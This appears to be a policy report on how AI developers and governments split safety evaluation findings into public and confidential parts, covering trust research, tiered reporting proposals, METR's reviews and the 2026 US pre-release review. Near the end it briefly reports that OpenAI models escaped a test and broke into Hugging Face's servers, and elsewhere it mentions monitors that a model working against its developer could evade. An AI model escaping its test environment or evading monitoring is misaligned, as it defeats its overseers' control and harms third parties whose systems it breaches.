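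The public has no more confidence in the government than in AI companies. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Confidence in confidential disclosure to the government may therefore depend on which party is in power. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which few Americans thought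 that either party had an advantage in handling AI.

A large majority of Americans favour publication when asked about it directly. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults in which 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release. But the question about disclosure mentioned no drawback, such as help to attackers or a slower release, and people readily support a benefit when they don't have to weigh it against a drawback.

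In the same survey, however, when respondents had to choose whether to trust the government or Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% did not know enough to have an opinion. And 43% thought the rules AI companies propose for themselves are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Anthropic's transparency proposal would face the same suspicion, since it also comes from an AI company.

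Most Americans also want someone other than the developer to check AI products. Public Citizen, a consumer group that uses such polls to argue for regulation, cites a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured making developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. This support does not settle how much of a report should be public, since independent experts could also work in confidence.

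### Whether openness earns trust

Supporters of publication often say that it will build trust. Experiments only partly support this claim, and in some of them openness lowered trust.

*The effect of transparency in trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments with 381 students in the Netherlands and three with 279 students in South Korea. The Dutch students read government web pages about local air pollution, and the Korean students read pages about preventing identity theft. Depending on the experiment, the pages gave a complete account of how officials had reached a decision, a balanced account of a policy's strengths and weaknesses, or clear and timely information about its results. A control group saw no page. All the students then rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

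In South Korea, openness lowered ratings of the government's competence in all three experiments. They fell by 0.93 points after the complete account of a decision, by 0.4 after the balanced account of a policy, and by 1.06 after news of poor results. Good results did not raise them. The Dutch students barely reacted, although those who read about poor results rated competence lower than those who read about good ones. Ratings for honesty and benevolence did not change significantly in either country.

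The researchers suggest that Koreans expect more of authority and are more disappointed to see its limits. The experiments can't isolate culture as the cause, because students in the two countries read about different problems and different levels of government. The Korean groups were also small, and students at leading universities may not react like other citizens. More importantly for disclosure, the experiments compared students who read something with students who read nothing. An authority under public pressure can rarely say nothing, and more often chooses between a frank statement and a vague one.

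In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared vague, reassuring messages with messages that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features, using large representative samples totaling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen explains that people who hesitate because of a stated drawback have a reason that officials can discuss with them, whereas vagueness makes people feel that someone may be misleading them.

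The right to information may not be enough to build trust either. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two experiments in which researchers told American adults about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act or about open government data. Learning about freedom-of-information rights did not increase people's trust in agencies, and in some cases slightly reduced it. A developer is therefore unlikely to gain much trust by telling the public that documents exist.

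Documents that readers cannot understand may also do harm. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. These are self-reported explanations from people who were already hesitant, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment. They suggest that a long technical system card needs a plain summary to inform non-specialists.

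The accountability arguments do not depend on disclosure raising trust. If a company's safeguards are poor, a report on them should lower trust. But none of these experiments involved AI developers, who have products to sell. A frank account of a model's faults might improve a developer's reputation for honesty and still lose it customers, much as frankness about side effects raised trust but reduced acceptance of the vaccine. A company that expects this has another reason to stay silent unless its competitors must publish too.

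## The case for splitting each report into public and confidential parts

A report on a model's hacking skills may contain a date, a score, a description of the test and a working attack. Publishing the date is harmless, but publishing the attack could immediately help a criminal. Supporters of tiered disclosure therefore decide item by item what to make public, and they often divide a single finding. For example, a developer can report in a public summary that testers got past a safeguard and explain how they did it only in a confidential annex for officials. Laws in California, New York and the European Union use versions of this design.

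People who favor splitting reports assume that the public mostly needs general facts and that most of the danger lies in the details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two reasons to think this is often true. Companies can publish general details of a risk without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk, and they lose little by publishing what their competitors already know. The assumption is less likely to hold when readers need the sensitive evidence to judge a conclusion.

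### Which recipients get which information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what a developer knows into three categories. Details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and planned uses, go only to the government because competitors could exploit them. Information on risks and harms (including test results, incidents and near misses) and descriptions of safeguards also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. The version of a safety incident report shared outside government would therefore describe the dangerous use but not how the company trained the model.

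A government body that receives a report assesses it and plans a response. It can consult specialists elsewhere in government, ask the developer to explain a design decision, and run or request further tests. It can also recommend changes to the rules, such as a new computing threshold. Meanwhile, other developers check their own models for the same risk and adjust their safeguards.

Kolt and colleagues set conditions for each recipient. A government body should be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it impartially. Different bodies can receive different reports, so a company might tell a cybersecurity agency, but no other department, about a hacking capability. Other developers receive reports only if they contribute their own. The independent experts should know a field that officials know poorly and be good at spotting weaknesses.

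The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions improves the product and also reduces risk, so it is unclear whether competitors should see it. The paper's sample list for cybersecurity would have companies give competitors a complete report on any theft of model weights, which few would do willingly. The scheme also has no tier for the general public. Even the civil society experts must keep what they receive secure, so the paper mainly explains how to divide the confidential part of a report.

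### Before training and inside the company

Belfield asks what companies should disclose before a model exists, and includes the public among the possible recipients. The easiest item to publish is the testing plan, which covers which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Companies usually name the testers afterwards in system cards, so they can hardly claim that the names are a trade secret. If they publish the plan before training, outsiders can later check whether the tests took place as planned.

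Secrecy about the location of a training run protects less than it used to, because satellite images can show the gas turbines and power lines that supply a very large data centre. Secrecy about training data is harder to judge. Companies call the data commercially sensitive, and a rare dataset can give them an advantage, but critics allege that secrecy also hides copyrighted material whose owners could sue. "Commercially sensitive" can cover both information that a competitor would copy and information that would expose the company to a lawsuit, and only the first is a good reason to keep it from the public.

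Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply the same approach to models that companies use for their own work. They define these models by task, such as AI research or generating training data, so a model counts even if customers can use it too. For each of four kinds of information, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks:

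- **Capabilities.** Outsiders could see how far internal models exceed the public ones and how fast AI research is speeding up. But a company that revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research might provoke its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would publish only rough or rescaled figures for computing power. They would tell auditors and regulators first how an internal model is related to public ones, and publish this after a short delay.
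- **Usage.** The public would learn the general kinds of task, and trusted outsiders would learn where models work in the training process and how long they run without supervision. This could expose a company's working methods, or embarrass it if humans check little of the work.
- **Safety mitigations.** Companies can usually publish how they train a model to behave well. Details of the systems that catch bad behaviour should stay confidential, because an attacker, or a model working against its developer, could use them to avoid detection.
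- **Governance.** A company would disclose which internal uses it forbids, who has access and how staff can report problems. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that companies will cite a competitor's weaker rules to excuse their own, or avoid examining their own practices closely so as to have nothing bad to disclose.

Under one proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Companies that cannot disclose everything would prioritise four things: the worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards apply, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

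### An illustrative division of one evaluation

The companies' own proposal, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), comes closest to a template. It divides information about biological safety tests into material for the public, for trusted networks of experts and officials, and for the few people who must deal with a specific danger. The example below applies a similar division to hacking, using an imaginary company and made-up numbers.

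The company tests whether its model can complete a 30-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Its threshold is success in at least half of the attempts, and the model succeeds in six out of ten. Two further runs crash because of faults in the simulation. In a separate test, staff get past the model's safeguards in four of 200 attempts. The model also happens to find a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The company decides to release the model only to customers it has vetted.

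In the table, "confidential" items go to government testers, a regulator or an auditor, and "withheld" items stay with the company and anyone who has to fix the problem.

| Part of the evaluation | Public | Confidential | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the test was run | Date, model and testers | Log of every run | Nothing |
| Threshold | Success in half of the attempts | Any intelligence on attackers used to set it | Nothing |
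| Result | Six of ten; threshold crossed | Results for each step, with transcripts | Nothing |
| Method | 30 steps, ten scored attempts, no active defenders | Network design and the tools given to the model | Nothing |
| Prompts | One harmless example | Remaining test prompts | Prompts that still defeat the safeguards |
| Failures | Two crashed runs; four safeguard failures in 200 | Causes of the crashes; types of safeguard failure | The unknown software flaw |
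| Safeguards | Types used and overall failure rate | Monitoring rules and stress tests | Passwords and keys for the monitoring system |
| Release decision | Decision, main reasons and who made it | Full risk assessment, including staff objections | Nothing |

The company publishes that it ran the test because outsiders otherwise could not tell a bad result from a missing test. It publishes the threshold because six successes out of ten mean little without one, and because it could otherwise move the threshold after seeing the score. The public score gives an attacker almost no help, but the results for each step are more useful because they show where the model got stuck and what a human would have to add.

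Readers need to know that the network had no defenders, or they will overestimate the model, but they do not need the network's design, and publishing it would let developers train future models on the test. The Forum recommends publishing one sample question with any dangerous details removed, and the example does the same with a prompt.

The Forum would let national security agencies receive details of specific weaknesses in a model when they need them for a decision. The example is stricter about the working prompts and the software flaw. Some agencies also break into networks, so the company tells only the software's maintainers about the flaw until they have fixed it, and can then publish it. The Forum suggests sharing weaknesses in a model more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months.

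Companies have already promised to publish some of the information about release decisions that would go in the public part. For example, OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning, and Stelling and colleagues record that Microsoft has committed to publishing a model's risk classification.

The division could have been different if the model had failed every attempt. The company would then be claiming that the model lacked a dangerous ability, and some experts the Forum cites want more openness about such claims so that outsiders can check them. Once a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The public would then get the fullest reports on the least dangerous models. Publishing less about more dangerous models makes sense for attack methods, but it is a poor rule for scores and safeguard failures. The example keeps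 those public because they matter most to the public when the model is dangerous.

### Who decides the split

Usually the company decides which parts of its own report to publish, and it benefits if unflattering results stay private. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies will make this decision until people better understand the risks of each disclosure. The Forum would keep information confidential by default, sharing it more widely only with high confidence that this would do no harm. The Seoul commitments instead require a reason for withholding information.

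To limit the company's discretion, Kolt and colleagues suggest that independent experts advise governments on what developers should report. Under their proposal, the law could also punish careless or deliberate misreporting while protecting companies from liability for taking part. If a government also decided in advance which items must be public, a company could not choose them after seeing its score. But the company would still have to judge whether a particular result was too dangerous to publish, and someone else would need to see the full report to check that judgement.

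### Whether the public can trust a summary

Readers of a public summary cannot compare it with the confidential version. METR read both versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and the differences show why this matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

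METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters most when a figure is so close to the threshold. Checking a summary for false statements would not have caught this omission. A checker also has to ask whether someone who reads only the summary would reach a different conclusion from someone who reads the full report.

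Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a company's report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead. Published statements form a written record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be wrong. This record deters a company only if the company expects to be found out, so Charnock and colleagues also call for stronger outside oversight.

An auditor who has read both versions can attach a statement about what the public one leaves out. METR did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote a public report that they could not veto. In it, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

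METR acknowledged weaknesses in this arrangement. A company could withdraw without the public knowing, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant. To protect its working relationships, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. Its statement is still much better evidence than a company's own assurance, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

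A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential annex alongside the summary, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws. If the company later had to release the annex, readers could use the hash to check whether it had been rewritten to match the summary, though the hash would not prove that the summary was fair.

### Whether companies will make everything confidential

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how little evidence might reach the public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions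 about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Other reviews were redacted less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, while the later assessment drew on extensive private data. A company has less to redact when the evaluator has seen less, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Redactions also depend on the subject, since information about how to speed up AI research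 is unusually valuable to competitors.

Cotra (2026), who has investigated AI incidents with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should see as much of the evidence as possible, not just evaluators' conclusions, so that they can form their own views. Cotra accepts that outsiders must still trust evaluators not to lie. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so two competent evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from one who is too friendly to the company. Competitors also learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, and private sharing between them has proved difficult.

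METR says that much of the evidence in the November assessment was open to several interpretations. The assumption behind tiered disclosure is weakest here, because readers needed the sensitive details to judge the conclusion. Cotra admits that evaluators will have to accept some redactions to protect intellectual property. On questions like this one, the public can therefore learn from a split report what an evaluator believes, but has only limited means of deciding whether to agree.

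Supporters of tiered disclosure have better answers where the details are less central. The four priorities that Charnock and colleagues propose could serve as a public minimum, with set dates for releasing some of the rest. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. It would also help if every company had to fill in the same standard form, as in the hacking example, because readers would notice an empty public column and could ask why a competitor had filled it in. The form would need regular updating because companies might treat it as the most they have to disclose, and Charnock and colleagues recognise this danger in their own list.

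## The confidential pre-release review in the United States

The American pre-release review of 2026 is the largest trial of confidential disclosure so far. Leading American developers take part, and in June 2026 alone the government restricted three models while officials were still writing the rules. The White House decided what to make public, and it has withheld almost everything, including the rules, the results, and the names of the organisations that receive new models early.

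### What section 3 of the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order covers several kinds of cyber defence, and section 3 creates the review. Trump gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework. The standards institute that houses CAISI has only a consulting role.

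A "classified benchmarking process" tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn exactly why its model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the usual procedure for federal standards, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites comments, also does not apply to classified criteria.

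The framework covers three kinds of dealings between a developer and the government:

1. The developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must meet "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
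3. The developer and the government can together select the trusted partners, organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. If the partners then have the model to themselves for three weeks, public release can come more than seven weeks after the government first sees it.

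An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. That is true only if a company would have waited a month to release the finished model anyway.

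Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model, so a company can refuse to hand over a model. But as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told his followers on the day of the signing, a company can't refuse the designation, which the NSA applies using a test that the company can't see or contest. The licensing provision also doesn't limit what officials do under other laws, which became important ten days later.

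The nondisclosure terms protect the developer's secrets, and section 3 does not require anyone to publish a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined the criteria too narrowly. It also noted that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

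### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

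CAISI had published reports on only some of its tests, so this stopped less publishing than readers might infer from the figure of more than 40 evaluations that NIST gave in May. That figure counts the evaluations CAISI had completed, and ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* describes it the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The officials therefore ended a practice that CAISI had chosen to follow, without breaking any promise to the public.

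Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had shown businesses which Chinese models to avoid.

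Both reports that Budd cited concern models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could already download and test. The reports therefore revealed little about what the models could do, while a company considering one could learn about its security flaws. This makes a general halt a poor response to the worry about attackers. A short pause would have been reasonable while the agencies agreed on who could publish what, but officials could have kept unreleased models and attack methods out of CAISI's reports without stopping them all.

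### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the same week, Anthropic released Mythos 5, its strongest model at cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version for the public. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on both models. The non-profit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, states that officials had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

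The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality within an hour and a half.

Outside specialists had to look for the reason in other evidence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, some of them Chinese, and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the ban had a factual basis. Stamos might have been wrong, because officials could have had classified evidence he had not seen. But the government is not known to have published technical findings on either model, so nobody outside the government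 could compare his judgement with the official one.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Fable 5 was meant to be the safer model, but it was for everyone, and officials may have cared more about who would use a model than about how powerful it was. On 30 June the bureau lifted its controls on both.

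Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned. If so, the confidential route may have improved the models' security in less than three weeks. The public does not know what the concerns were, what Anthropic changed, or whether the changes would have taken as long without a ban.

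The episode also bears on the argument that companies speak more frankly in private. Anthropic had briefed officials on the dangers of Mythos Preview in the spring. By June, Sacks was complaining on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". He blamed the warning for alarming everyone, though he conceded there was some truth in it. This does not prove that the briefing led to the ban, but another developer could easily conclude that a frank warning to officials can be followed by a 90-minute deadline.

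Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it objected to some military uses of AI, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Protect Democracy cites past retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to assume the government is acting in good faith. Even a short published finding would have given the administration a way to answer that suspicion.

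### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, without waiting for a directive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick on 24 June, and the company announced the restriction two days later. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the model. OpenAI did not name them.

The company cooperated but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. It described the restricted period as a temporary step towards wider availability within weeks, and released the model on 9 July.

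OpenAI also maintained that the model did not cross its own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It acknowledged that other tools could add unforeseen risks. Outsiders can't tell whether the government used a stricter standard than OpenAI did or wanted a precaution that did not depend on any threshold. The order's test and framework were not due until 1 August, so officials may have been judging each case individually. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill on frontier AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without a law or a process.

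Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. That made three leading developers that had let officials see or restrict a new model before the voluntary framework existed. After the directive to Anthropic, it is hard to know how voluntary their cooperation was. Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that the scheme could become an expected standard, with informal pressure on companies that stayed out.

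### The framework that the White House has not published

In early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and rules on who could access new models. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an official announcement was possible within a week, but none came. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had met its deadline, but did not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

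The next day officials went through it at the White House with a group of companies that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Forlini's sources described the document as a draft, while other outlets reported that it was finished. What is known about its contents comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, give these details:

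- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. The framework apparently does not define the last two terms clearly.
- Companies submit a model when it is as close as possible to being ready for launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

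If these accounts are right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities, whereas the framework's threshold of "national security risk" could include help with biological weapons. The framework also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the order makes no exception for them.

The limit on employees would be significant because many proposals for AI oversight ignore companies' internal use of unreleased models. But companies submit models only when they are nearly ready, so most internal use would already have taken place. Outsiders can't tell how strict the limit is, because they have only a few words from unnamed sources, not the actual text.

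On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis of the scheme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It sued the agencies on 1 September. It argues in its memorandum that the order makes only the benchmarking classified, and that the framework is a separate document that the order does not label as classified.

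By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all of the useful content was blacked out. The pages showed little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is the latest known development, and there is no sign that the White House has since published the framework.

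### Which parts needed to be secret

The administration has given few reasons for the secrecy. The official who announced in August that the framework was finished acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. According to TechRadar's report on the lawsuit, the White House has argued that aspects of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret. Some clearly do, but most critics want to see other aspects.

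The individual test tasks should stay secret so that developers can't train a model to do badly or well on them. A company that knew the exact threshold could aim to score just below it, which is a similar reason to hide it. The government also needs to protect a model's weights while it holds them, and to keep any software flaws the model finds secret until they are fixed.

Londoño argues that the general rules are different. An attacker would learn nothing about how to break into a computer from a definition like the reported one. OpenAI published its definition of a "critical" cyber capability, and in August it announced that an unreleased model might meet it. The government has been more secretive about its standard than OpenAI was about a specific, potentially dangerous model.

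Secrecy is also harder to justify because officials have already discussed the document with several large, competing companies. If the definitions or the review procedure were useful to a foreign intelligence service, that briefing would have made them harder to protect. American law allows agencies to withhold certain unclassified records, including trade secrets, but neither the length of a review nor the criteria for choosing a partner is a company's trade secret.

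Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The combination is worse than either feature alone because a company can decline a review, or do less than the framework specifies, without outsiders noticing. Publishing voluntary rules would let outsiders see which companies fell short, and making secret rules mandatory would let them at least assume that every company was complying.

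Critics on both sides of politics wanted the text of the rules, which they need to make their case whether they think the government does too much or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, compared it to a rulebook that only the regulated companies may read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter in September from more than 25 organisations of the left and right.

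In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this failure can't know whether the federal review tests for it, or whether their remedies repeat or conflict with what the government asks for. Congress faces a similar lack of information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house for software flaws that the administration set up in July under section 2 of the same order. A senior official acknowledged that the clearing house depended on legal protections for companies that share information. Those protections were due to expire within months, and the administration wanted Congress to extend them, though it had not named the participants or the terms.

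### Who gets new models early

Being a trusted partner has commercial value. A bank that gets a strong cyber model a month early can find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. A security firm can build a product on the model while its competitors wait. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America and reports that outsiders do not understand how the programme works.

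The government has not publicly disclosed the partners' names, the criteria for choosing them, or whether any partner is a foreign government.

Anthropic handled this more openly in April, when it named eleven partners for Mythos Preview. Naming every partner could help someone steal a powerful hacking model by showing which organisations hold it. But that concern doesn't apply to publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, or to letting rejected applicants appeal. Without these, a company that was left out can't find out whether it failed a security requirement, applied too late or lacked the right contacts. Ropes & Gray expects the selection to create tiers of companies, with some getting preferential access to the most capable models.

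Smaller developers have a related complaint about the rules. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August discussions, though Forlini's sources say some smaller firms attended the White House meeting. Companies that have seen the framework can plan their launches around the review and prepare their models for it, but the others have to guess how to do so.

Developers of open-weight models are outside the framework, so they face no 30-day wait, which could help them catch up. But Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A practical reason is that a Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model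 to an American intelligence agency.

### What the public learned about each clearance

By the end of July, the government had restricted or examined at least four models before their general release or re-release. The public knows roughly when each became available but very little about why.

| Model | What the government did | Explanation the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Restricted it on 12 June, allowed selected users on 26 June and lifted controls on 30 June | Lutnick's reference to "significant progress" on unspecified concerns |
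| Fable 5 | Restricted it on 12 June and lifted controls on 30 June | Reports that Anthropic had strengthened its security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved about 20 customers in June, before the release on 9 July | OpenAI's own statement that the model was below its risk threshold |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | Google's announcement that it had provided access |

None of these explanations is a government finding about what a model can do. They don't let a customer tell whether officials found a model harmless, found a danger that the company then fixed, or accepted a danger because the benefits seemed greater. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions, without evidence others can verify. The voluntary accord that AI companies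 signed at the White House in September added outside audits but did not explain these earlier decisions.

A short public notice for each model could give the dates of the review, the agencies involved, the kinds of risk they tested, whether the company had to change anything and whether any restrictions remained. UK AISI published much more than this about Mythos Preview.

Notices would have one real drawback for the government. If officials announced whether each model had crossed the classified threshold, outsiders could compare the results with the models' scores on public tests and gradually work out where the threshold lay. Outsiders can already infer some of this, because a release limited to trusted partners suggests that officials are worried about the model. The government could reduce the risk by leaving the designation out of the notice, or by publishing it only once the model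 is on general sale and anyone can measure what it can do.

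## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

The disclosure rules in California, New York and the European Union are public, unlike the White House framework. All three require developers to publish some information and report other information in confidence. They differ most in how much regulators receive beyond what developers publish, and regulators in California and New York receive little.

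California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What California requires developers to publish

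California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

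A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

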